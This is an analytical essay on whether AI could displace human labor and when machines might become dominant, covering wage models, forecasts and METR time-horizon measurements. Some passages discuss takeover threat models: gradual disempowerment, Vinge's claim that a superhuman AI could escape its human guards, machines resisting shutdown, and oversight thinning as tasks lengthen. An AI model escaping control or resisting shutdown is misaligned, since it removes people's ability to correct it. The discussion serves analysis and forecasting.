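Gregory Clark recounts in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that the number of working horses in Britain peaked in 1901, at 3.25 million, long after the railways arrived. Trains took over the long journeys, but horses still carted goods to and from the station. Trucks and tractors could do those jobs too, and by 1924 fewer than two million working horses remained. Clark points out that there was always some wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but it was too low to pay for the horse's feed.

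Demand for human labor has grown through two centuries of mechanization. This is weak evidence that it will keep growing, because demand for horses also grew until engines could do all their jobs. In the lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek argues that those two centuries were unusual. For most of history, land was scarce and people were easy to replace. The Industrial Revolution made labor the scarce input, and AI could end that scarcity by making labor something people can manufacture.

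The comparison between people and horses fails because horses were property, and their owners stopped breeding them when their work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them. Unlike horses, people own land, homes and shares and elect governments, and companies need them as customers.

Being a customer protects people least, because most people depend on wages for the money they spend. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an argument by Falk and Tsoukalas that AI layoffs reduce demand across the economy. A company that replaces its staff saves all of their wages but loses only the small part of their spending that went on its own products, so it has little reason to keep them. If every company does the same, their customers have less to spend. Companies could then sell to people who live on profits, to governments or to one another. Ownership and votes could protect even people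 who earned nothing from work, as long as they kept what they owned and their right to vote.

### Why people might keep paid work

People might also keep their jobs even if machines were better at everything, because of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo explained in 1817. A party has a comparative advantage in making one thing if it gives up less of another to make it than its trading partner does.

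Suppose that an economy produces only reports and meals:

| | Reports per hour | Meals per hour | Reports given up for each meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One machine | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| One person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or cook 10 meals in an hour, while a person can write one report or cook two meals. The machine is a hundred times better at reports but only five times better at meals. If the machine cooks for an hour while ten people write, they produce 10 meals and 10 reports. If the people cook and the machine writes, they produce 20 meals and 100 reports. Both sides benefit from trading at any price between half a report and ten reports per meal. At four reports per meal, a cook earns eight reports an hour instead of the one she could write herself. The machine's owner gets each meal for four reports instead of the ten the machine could write in the time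 it takes to cook one.

The example assumes that trading takes no time. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss the common comparison of people with ants, which is used to question whether a far more capable party would bother to trade with a weaker one. Katja Grace argued in *We Don't Trade with Ants* (2023) that ants could do useful jobs for us, such as cleaning pipes, if we could tell them what we wanted. People can talk to machines, so they are better placed than ants. But the cook's two meals save the machine only 12 minutes. If it had to spend 15 minutes instructing her and correcting her mistakes, nobody would hire her. Some experiments with human-AI teams have already found that people made the AI's results worse.

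The argument from comparative advantage also assumes property rights. It explains how two parties gain by trading, but without those rights the stronger party could take what it wants instead.

### When machines become cheap

The cook earns a good wage because the machine has something better to do. Suppose reports sell for $1 each. A machine then earns $100 an hour by writing, and its owner would switch it to cooking only if meals sold for more than $10. A person who cooks two meals an hour can therefore earn up to $20. In general:

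highest wage = cost of a machine-hour × (person's output per hour / machine's output per hour)

For cooking, the ratio is 2/10. If companies keep building machines, competition pushes the cost of a machine-hour down toward what it takes to build and run one. Suppose also that a person needs to earn $3 an hour to live:

| Cost of a machine-hour | Cost of a machine-made meal | Most a person can earn per hour | Enough to live on? |
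|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $10 | $20 | Yes |
| $50 | $5 | $10 | Yes |
| $15 | $1.50 | $3 | Barely |
| $5 | $0.50 | $1 | No |

In every row, the person has a comparative advantage in cooking. According to the theory, both sides gain from trade, but the weaker side may not gain enough to live on. After 1901, many British horses could still do useful work, but it wasn't worth enough to pay for their feed.

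*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) presents a model with a similar result. In this model, the wages of workers who compete with AI fall with the price of AI, regardless of how many of them lose their jobs. The pay of workers whose skills complement AI rises faster than the economy grows.

Software workers could also multiply very quickly. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom warns that if human minds ran on computers, unlimited copying could soon lead to the situation Thomas Malthus described, in which population growth keeps incomes at subsistence level. People competing with such programs would face wages set by the cost of the programs' electricity and share of a chip, which could be far below what a person needs to live on.

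However, the table leaves out what a dollar can buy. In the last row, $1 still buys two machine-made meals, because the machines have made meals cheaper. If the price of everything people needed fell as fast as their wages, the lower wages would do them no harm. But food and housing require land, and machines can't make more of it. If the owners of data centers and solar farms bid up the price of land, a person's wage could be too low to pay for housing, even if it would buy plenty of reports.

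### Economic models of full automation

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what happens when machines become abundant. He assumes that computers with enough computing power can do every kind of work, including physical work through robots, and that computing power grows without limit. Some work, such as growing food or producing energy, is a bottleneck because the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Other work, such as crafts and hospitality, is supplementary.

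Restrepo explains that people could not remain the only ones doing bottleneck work like the cook's. If people alone did one kind of essential work, the amount done would stay the same while machines produced more and more of everything else. The shortage would hold back the whole economy until it became worthwhile to use machines for that work too. People could keep working alongside the machines, but they could earn no more than the cost of the computing power needed to replace them. People who did supplementary work would earn less than that, because otherwise machines would take over their work too.

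Pay therefore stops growing while the economy continues to grow. Let H be the computing power needed to replace everyone's work, and Q the computing power that machines have. The most that labor can receive as a share of income is:

labor's share = H / (Q + H)

When machines have as much computing power as it would take to replace everyone, labor's share is at most 50 percent. It is at most 10 percent when they have nine times as much, and 1 percent when they have 99 times as much.

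Restrepo also argues that total wages would be higher than before the machines arrived. If some workers moved to a zone without AI, they could go on producing what they always had. If they earned less than that in the wider economy, their move would raise total output, which cannot happen if competitive markets already use everyone efficiently. Wages must therefore be at least as high as before.

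That argument works only if labor and computing power are the only scarce inputs. People in the zone would need farmland, and machine owners could outbid them for it. Restrepo answers that wages and land rents together would still rise, and that people own the land, but this wouldn't help those who own none.

Restrepo also starts from an economy with no computing. In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the benefit to workers "much less assured" because today's economy is already partly automated. Many people now earn a premium because they do work that automated production requires and machines can't do. In Restrepo's model, that premium disappears when machines become able to do the last of the tasks that a group of workers does. If a lack of software had been holding automation back, the group's wages drop suddenly.

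*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) simulates how automation could affect wages. If AI automates about 1 percent of tasks a year, wages and output rise almost together, at about 2 percent a year. If it automates all tasks within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete, while the economy ends up growing by 18 percent a year. If it automates most tasks quickly but takes much longer over the hardest ones, wages collapse, then recover as new machines and buildings make the remaining human labor scarce again. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) describes this as a race between automation, which tends to lower wages, and investment, which raises them.

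Machines may also stay scarce for longer than Restrepo assumes. Thompson and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys in ordinary processors improved by 48 percent a year from 1994 to 2004, but by only 8 percent a year from 2008 to 2013. They also cite a study of visual tasks which estimated that it would pay to keep employing people for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. But they also report that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have. A company can also rent one general-purpose model to thousands of customers, so such a model may replace workers sooner than estimates for specialized vision systems suggest.

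### Lower share, higher pay

A smaller share of income for labor doesn't necessarily mean lower pay. If output per worker doubles while labor's share falls from 60 to 50 percent, wages rise by two-thirds. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that this is the more likely outcome for now. They estimate that in all twelve industrialized countries they studied, labor's share is above the level that would maximize wages, and that its decline accounted for 16 percent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. In a model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), wages also rise, but output rises faster, so labor's share falls.

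These results are about moderate automation, and Restrepo's are about its end point, so both could be right. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, cover the years in between, up to 2030. They present three scenarios for the United States and attach no probabilities to them:

| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that people or machines do with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
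| Part of that work that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with an economy without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |

In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers, such as managers, programmers and clerks, is unemployed. Cognitive wages are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI, but wages in other jobs, such as construction, are 34 percent higher. Labor's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. These figures imply that workers as a whole would earn about the same as without AI, while owners of capital would earn about 80 percent more.

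Anthropic's own institute published the study, though its extreme scenario does little to promote AI. Builders do so well in the model because it leaves out rapid advances in robotics. If robots improved soon afterward, builders could lose those gains.

Labor's share of income matters more to the question of dominance than the wage does. A person whose pay stays the same while the economy grows tenfold can buy as much as before, but has a tenth of their former influence on what the economy produces.

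### How institutions could stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose influence over the economy, the state and their own future without any machine trying to take control. Their central claim is that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mainly because institutions need human work and cooperation. If machines can provide both, the pressure to serve people weakens.

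In the United States, workers receive about 60 percent of GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of it. Companies therefore mostly make things people want, and they depend on workers who can strike or resign. They have reasons to rely on AI instead, because it can work without rest, can be copied, and requires no minimum wage or payroll contributions. Companies that insist on human approval for every decision may lose business to those that don't. The shift away from human workers could begin before AI can do their work, because few people will train for a career they expect machines to take over.

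Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of economic loss. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or even get richer, but most of the economy serves purposes other than their own. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities. Relative disempowerment would be easy to miss, since wages and GDP might both look healthy.

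Culture also depends on people, because ideas have always needed human minds to spread. An ideology that ruined its followers therefore tended to die out with them. AI systems can now write, recommend and repeat ideas to one another, and an idea that spreads this way could survive however much it harmed people. Kulveit and colleagues' example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories about Sydney became training data, and unrelated models could later imitate it after a few lines of prompting. Sydney is only a weak example of an idea that can survive without people, because it did little harm and people found it entertaining enough to write about.

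States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments built schools and extended the vote partly because they wanted skilled workers and willing armies, and even a dictator has to worry that the police will refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that taxed AI companies and used automated police would have much less to fear. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to rentier states, which get their income from sources such as oil and tend to be less responsive to their citizens because they don't need their taxes.

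Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links between these institutions can harm people, even though one institution might protect them if another failed. A company that profits from automation can spend the money on advertising and on lobbying against regulation. If the state supports everyone who has lost a job, people become more dependent on a state that now needs them less.

### Ownership, redistribution and law

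One strong objection is that machines don't own anything. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) cites a legal analysis by Oberson, who concludes that giving AI systems legal personality or tax status is unworkable, so tax obligations have to fall on people or companies. Under present law, then, everything a machine earns belongs to people, directly or through companies and governments. Horses had no such protection when tractors replaced them, because people owned both.

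This is a good reply to the claim that machines would take all the income, but a weaker one to the claim that most people would lose out, because the owners could be few or live abroad. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) makes foreign ownership of AI technology a central variable, because profits that leave a country are hard for it to tax. Thompson and colleagues add that the owners' wealth could give them overwhelming political power.

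Ownership might also stop giving people control. Suppose cautious owners insist on understanding what their machines do and earn 8 percent a year, while others let the machines decide and earn 10 percent. If both groups start with half of all capital and reinvest everything, the cautious owners have only 29 percent after 50 years, even though no one has taken anything from them. The less cautious owners could still dismiss their machines, but machines that nobody closely supervised would be directing most capital. A law requiring every owner to supervise their machines would remove the less cautious owners' advantage, if rival countries adopted it too.

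Governments could also redistribute the income. *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (Weinzierl, 2025) notes that earlier economic upheavals led to the welfare state, the modern income tax and value-added tax, though sometimes late. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) proposes that governments replace taxes on wages with taxes on consumption while people are still the main consumers. If autonomous machines later absorb most resources for their own purposes, people's consumption becomes too small a tax base, and governments have to tax the machines' capital.

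Korinek and Lockwood compare this last tax to a harvest: taking too much slows the capital's growth, while taking too little leaves people with few of the benefits. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, often estimated at about 4 percent. If the capital earned 10 percent a year, the capital and the tax revenue could both still grow by 6 percent a year. People could live well on this revenue without working, but only if they could collect the tax from the systems that ran most of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood recommend acting early, through public investment funds and broad ownership of AI companies.

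Kulveit and colleagues would answer that the earlier reforms happened when states needed workers and soldiers. The record of rentier states is more mixed than their argument suggests. Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, probably because it already had strong institutions when it found the oil. Democracies also spend heavily on pensioners because they vote, even though they do little paid work. But working people support pensions partly because they expect to need them, and machines would have no such reason. Still, both cases suggest that people can keep their rights after they stop being economically useful, especially if they secure those rights while they still are.

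*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual account, points out that the account also assumes AI keeps improving while people's power declines. People who were losing their jobs might elect governments that restricted AI, and they would have the most leverage early on, while machines still depended on their labor. Kulveit and colleagues think competition between countries would make such limits hard to keep, and Moravec said the same of societies in 1978. The reply to both is that rivals can sometimes make agreements, though often they don't.

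People might give up control without any competitive pressure. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that some people in San Francisco's AI industry regard rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. She objects that most of humanity has not consented to it. Elections and property law offer little protection against a handover that voters and owners choose, but they give people who disagree a way to resist.

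### Jobs, adoption and output in 2026

So far, AI has changed how some people work much more than it has changed the economy. Korinek and colleagues cite a Census Bureau survey in which 18 percent of American firms used AI in late 2025. Larger firms were more likely to use it, so the firms using AI employed 32 percent of workers. In 23 percent of firms, workers used generative AI for their own tasks. Even firms that use AI don't use it for most tasks. Korinek and colleagues' estimates for mid-2026 imply that AI played a part in about 1.4 percent of all work.

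They describe the effects on the labor market as relatively muted. This fits both their modest scenario and the early stages of their extreme one, since the three scenarios hardly differ before 2028. The current effects are therefore a poor guide to later ones, just as the number of working horses in 1901 would have been a poor guide to the number in 1924.

Pay for new hires may be an exception. Korinek and colleagues note that the evidence on starting wages in the jobs most exposed to AI is mixed. If companies are using AI for the simpler tasks they used to give to beginners, starting wages would be among the first to fall. Lower starting wages would also give people less reason to train for those jobs, leading to the early loss of investment in human skills that Kulveit and colleagues predict.

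AI's benefits also look smaller in workplaces than in single conversations. Korinek and colleagues cite an estimate from conversations with Claude implying that people do tasks about five times as fast with AI. They assume gains of only 35 to 57 percent, based on evidence from field trials and leading firms. Gains of that size on 1.4 percent of all work would raise the economy's productivity by about half a percent.

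One possible explanation comes from *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026), which argues that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of checking it, so checking becomes the limit on growth. The overloaded reviewers at the software company that He and colleagues studied fit this account.

If checking is the bottleneck, people who can do it well should earn more for a while, as complementary workers do in the models. Like the horses that carried goods from the railway stations, they would be in demand because of the new machines. This would last until machines could check the work reliably or companies decided to sell it unchecked. Catalini and colleagues warn that selling unchecked work could lead to a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output rises but much of it is of no real use to anyone.

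## When machines could become dominant

Machines would become dominant in several stages: human-level ability at mental work, AI research with no people involved, self-sufficiency, and control. Forecasts about intelligent machines usually give a single date rather than one for each stage.

Years or decades could separate these stages, and control could come before self-sufficiency if people handed it over. Many forecasters have treated them as a single event. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the idea of a technological "singularity", a point beyond which nobody can predict human affairs. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected the human era to end a month or two, or even a day or two, after machines became more intelligent than people.

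### Forecasts from the 1960s to the 1990s

American Heritage (2001) describes two predictions from the 1960s by Marvin Minsky and Herbert Simon, who helped found AI research. Vinge quotes one by I. J. Good. Connor (1995), in *Machines 'could take over planet'*, reported what Warwick told a scientific meeting. An Elon University database records what Moravec told Wired that same year. The table includes grades for these predictions and for the forecasts by the 1980s authors.

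| Author and year | Claim | Due | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Someone will probably build an "ultraintelligent machine" within the twentieth century | 2000 | Missed |
| Simon, 1960s | Machines can do "any work that a man can do" | 1985 | Missed |
| Minsky, 1967 | The problem of AI is "substantially solved" within a generation | About 1997 | Missed |
| Jastrow, 1978 | The computer is "an emergent form of life" in 15 years or so | About 1993 | Too vague to grade |
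| Jastrow, 1978 | Silicon begins to match the brain's reasoning power in the 1990s | 1999 | Missed |
| Jastrow, 1978 | A new intelligent species evolves in about a million years | About the year 1,000,000 | Nobody can check it |
| Moravec, 1978 | $10 million buys a computer fast enough for human equivalence | 2000 | Met by his 1978 estimate of the brain |
| Moravec, 1978 | Human-equivalent machines cost a year's salary | 1998 | Missed |
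| Moravec, 1978 | "Truly smart machines" exist | 2010 | Missed |
| Stonier, 1984 | Machines far surpass people in decades, centuries or millennia | None | Too vague to fail |
| de Garis, 1989 | Artilects become possible in 20 to 50 years | 2009 to 2039 | Open |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence arrives between 2005 and 2030 | 2030 | Open |
| Warwick, 1995 | A computer matches some human thinking within 50 years | 2045 | Met, but calculators already had |
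| Warwick, 1995 | Intelligent machines could begin to take over the planet | 2100 | Open |
| Moravec, 1995 | Robots are as smart as people | 2040 | Open |

Apart from Moravec's claim about hardware, every claim that had a clear test and has come due was too early. His hardware claim did surprisingly well. In 1978 he thought a brain was worth a million PDP-10s, or a trillion instructions a second. IBM's ASCI White, the fastest computer of 2000, could do about 12 trillion operations a second and cost about $110 million, so $10 million bought roughly a trillion. (By his later estimate of 100 trillion, he was out by a factor of 100.)

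*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) predicted that cheap machines would have hardware to match the brain in the 2020s. A graphics card that sold for $1,600 in 2022 does about 80 trillion operations a second, which is close to the speed the paper estimated was needed, but it has only about a four-thousandth of the estimated memory.

His forecast for 2010 had a much weaker basis. He noticed that evolution took about 300 million years to get from the first neurons to worms, about as long again to reach simple vertebrates, and about as long again to reach people. Engineers had developed electronic switching by 1920, computers by 1950 and "semi-intelligent" machines by 1980, so he expected the next step after another 30 years. But regular intervals in evolution are no reason to expect them in engineering.

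Of these writers, only Vinge explained why hardware forecasts would prove more accurate than forecasts of intelligence. He expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, so intelligent machines would come only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. He gave two versions of his own forecast. He first wrote that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years, a period that ended in 2023. He then added, to be more specific, that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

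Several predictions could hardly fail because they were vague or allowed so much time. Jastrow gave no test for "an emergent form of life", and Kemeny had thought the computers of 1972 already qualified as one. In 1984 Stonier gave a range that extended to thousands of years. By 1988 he thought it very likely that machines would overtake people during the lifetime of his generation's children, which still allows several decades.

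Warwick mostly predicted what "could" happen, and a prediction of that kind is not wrong if the event doesn't happen by the date given. According to the publisher's description of his 1997 book, *March of the Machines*, robots could be as intelligent as people in ten years. Marshall reported Warwick's view that people could be at the mercy of computers by 2050, and Warwick's own 1997 article put human-level machines in the "not too distant future".

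This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who predicts intelligence from hardware alone. It is a weaker reason to distrust forecasters who can measure what machines already do, which nobody could do usefully in 1978.

### What current forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. By the group's definitions, an AI company has an "automated coder" if it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. It has a "superhuman AI researcher" if it would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. A "top-expert-dominating AI" would be better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

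These definitions are clear, but the group's dates have moved a great deal. Its December 2025 model put the automated coder in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034, according to the Japanese review *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026). These dates were later than before, partly because the group had added shortages of power, data centers and chips to the model. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development substantially (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

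Metaculus, a website where people make and score forecasts, has forecasts for when two kinds of general AI will arrive. The weaker kind must pass a version of the Turing test, do well on tests of language and school mathematics, and learn an old video game. The stronger kind must pass a harder Turing test, answer expert questions, write programs, and assemble a complicated model car from its instructions. In July 2026 the site's forecasts were August 2028 for the weaker kind and October 2032 for the stronger.

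The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. Its report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), requires artificial general intelligence to outdo the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that it would exist before 2100 and, if it did, expected it to arrive in 2050. Together, these answers imply only about a 40 percent chance by 2050. The panel answered before most of the evidence from late 2026 was available, and the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

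In an older survey, the largest, the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Grace and colleagues (2024) published the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The researchers gave a 50 percent chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, and the same chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply by 2116.

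| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weaker general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Stronger general AI | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI better than top-tenth professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
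| AI Impacts, late 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, late 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every occupation | 2116 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so the two AI Impacts answers should be much closer together than 69 years. The gap suggests that many researchers had no settled view and reacted to the wording. The survey's date for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in the previous survey, in 2022. The survey is weak evidence that people who build AI know when it will reach a given level, though they clearly know a lot about how it works.

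### How METR measures time horizons

Much of the disagreement about dates comes down to how people read one measurement. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR measures it in four steps:

1. It collects tasks from programming, cybersecurity and machine learning, with results that a computer can check.
2. It times skilled people doing the tasks.
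3. It has each AI system attempt the same tasks and records how often the system succeeds.
4. It fits a curve to the results, and finds the length of task at which the success rate falls to 50 percent.

The curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50 percent time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and k is 1, the system succeeds at 50 percent of 16-hour tasks, 80 percent of 4-hour tasks and 20 percent of 64-hour tasks. It succeeds 99 percent of the time only on tasks of 10 minutes or less.

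In METR's original study, which Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) summarizes, 13 models attempted 170 tasks. GPT-2, from 2019, solved none of those that took people more than a minute, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that rate continued, METR expected AI to reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. Later measurements showed a doubling time of about four months.

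To find where success falls to 50 percent, METR needs plenty of tasks that a model fails. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so it was difficult to tell how much more it could do. METR's estimate for that model was 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported that Claude Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours in spring 2026, and METR called any higher value unreliable with the tasks it had.

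In November, METR published new results from longer, more open-ended tasks. The title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker where success depended on judgment. They scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, and when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Designing good tests is part of AI research, so this is direct evidence that AI could not yet do all of that research alone.

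The same proportional increase in task length can also mean different increases in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase. The horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to about 40 minutes for o1 at the end of 2024, which exaggerates the progress made in that period. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of time, which makes later progress look more impressive.

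In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are unlike real work. A computer has to be able to score them, hardly any involve other people or scarce resources, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. He concludes that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. That goes too far, because a system that can write a large program has a valuable skill even if it cannot calm an angry customer. But he is right that a horizon of 16 hours doesn't mean AI can take over any two-day job.

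### From 16 hours to a working year

A simple extrapolation starts from 16 hours in March 2026, when METR tested Mythos Preview:

number of doublings = log₂ (target / 16 hours)

A working month of 167 hours is 3.4 doublings away, and a working year of 2,000 hours is 7.0.

| Target | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | Spring 2027, after 14 months | Early 2028, after 24 months |
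| Working year (2,000 hours) | Summer 2028, after 28 months | Spring 2030, after 49 months |

The starting value is uncertain, but the dates depend more on the doubling time. If the true horizon in March 2026 was only 8 hours, every date would be one doubling later, which is four or seven months. The choice between those two doubling times changes the date for a horizon of one working year by almost two years.

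These dates are for a 50 percent chance of success, which is too low for most important work. A company running a power grid, for example, would want better odds before leaving a machine in charge for a year. If k is 1, a system with a horizon of 2,000 hours would succeed 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about 20 hours or less.

The extrapolation also assumes that someone gives the machine its task, its computers and its permissions. A long horizon therefore measures ability, and machines could do a year's work at a time without controlling any of the Earth's resources. To learn about control, researchers would have to test, for example, whether a machine could pay for its own computers or keep running after its owners tried to stop it.

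Longer task horizons make it easier for people to lose control gradually. Someone who checks a machine's work only when it finishes a task would check every two working days for 16-hour tasks, but only once a year for 2,000-hour tasks.

### AI that speeds up AI research

All the dates in the extrapolation would be too late if AI sped up its own development. The strongest evidence that this has begun comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published a report on November 5, 2026. Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The measure was an index of benchmark scores, including those of three unreleased models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration,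 and it saw no significant bottleneck ahead.

METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems) that Anthropic blacked out most of the reasoning behind that figure in the public version, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment. METR thought the true acceleration on easily measured tasks could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

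Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive. This seems hard to square with a company that is moving only twice as fast, but both could be true. If AI made about 55 percent of the work go 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go twice as fast:

speedup = 1 / (0.45 + 0.55 / 12) ≈ 2

The remaining 45 percent might be time spent waiting for experiments to run. The employees also likely overestimated, as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial did when they believed AI had saved them time.

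Lifland and colleagues concluded from the report that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is roughly 1 plus 80 percent of the extra 0.9. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given that speedup less than a 4 percent chance by November. Their simpler extrapolations now put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, and their full model, adjusted to fit the new figure, put it in February 2027. The surprise is good evidence that AI research had sped up more than they expected, but also a reason to doubt the model. They say they could not firmly explain where it had gone wrong.

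Small amounts of feedback can change the dates a lot. Suppose the next doubling of the time horizon takes four months and each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. AI would then reach a time horizon of one working year in December 2027, after 21 months instead of 28. If the pattern never stopped, the horizon would become infinite after 40 months, in July 2029. The formula is unreliable that far out because real research needs chips and experiments that take time. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call this kind of disagreement a "huge weakness" of forecasts based on time horizons. They also doubt whether any particular horizon would be enough for an automated coder.

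Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half. Anthropic's unreleased models make it harder to believe that the data reflect one sudden jump with no change in the underlying rate of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he notes that this explanation could fit the company's public models alone.

Naam makes a more basic objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that data from inside OpenAI and Google shows AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than on METR's tests. The length of tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. His evidence includes little or nothing from Anthropic, which has released less detailed data, so he and METR may both be right about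 the companies they studied.

METR also found small gains in another experiment, in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already made 82 improvements on this task. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1 percent improvement. With up to $10,000 to spend per run, the two best models achieved improvements of 1 and 1.5 percent. However, much of the easy progress had already been made, and companies have since built stronger models.

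### Chips, robots and trust

Even if AI automates AI research in 2027, machines may not become dominant soon afterward, partly because chips limit how fast computing can grow. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that a company that wanted to train a model with 100 times as much computing every two years would need ten times as much chip capacity each year, through more chips or more powerful ones. An analyst at Epoch AI called that unrealistic but thought a hundredfold increase every three years, which needs about five times as much capacity each year, might be feasible.

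The METR report suggests that better methods can partly make up for a shortage of chips. But a shortage of chips or electricity would still limit how many copies of a model could run at once, and new power stations take years to build.

Self-sufficiency would take longer still because it requires physical work. Suppose researchers solved robotics tomorrow, factories made a million capable robots in the first year, and output then doubled every year. It would take ten years to make a billion robots, which is less than a third of the number of people who work today. If the factories made a million robots in the first six months and output then doubled every six months, it would take five years. Robots that built robot factories might increase output faster, but they would need to mine metal and make motors before they could start.

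Companies may also be slow to hand over decisions to AI. *Faster, Please* argues that a new record for autonomy will not by itself persuade American companies to let AI take charge, because they aren't sure they can trust it. Laws that require a licensed person to approve a diagnosis or a bridge design can add to the delay.

Vinge thought that none of these delays would matter much, because nobody could confine a superhuman machine. He asked readers to imagine being locked up by masters who thought a million times more slowly. Such a prisoner could plan for ten years while five minutes passed outside, and would surely find a way to escape. His argument is persuasive about guards who have to outwit the prisoner, but less so about physical obstacles, since a machine that thought a million times faster would still have to wait years for a power station.

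The robot calculation is a guide to when machines could do without people, but machines could gain control much earlier if governments and companies let AI direct existing factories, armies and power stations.

### The pauses of 2026

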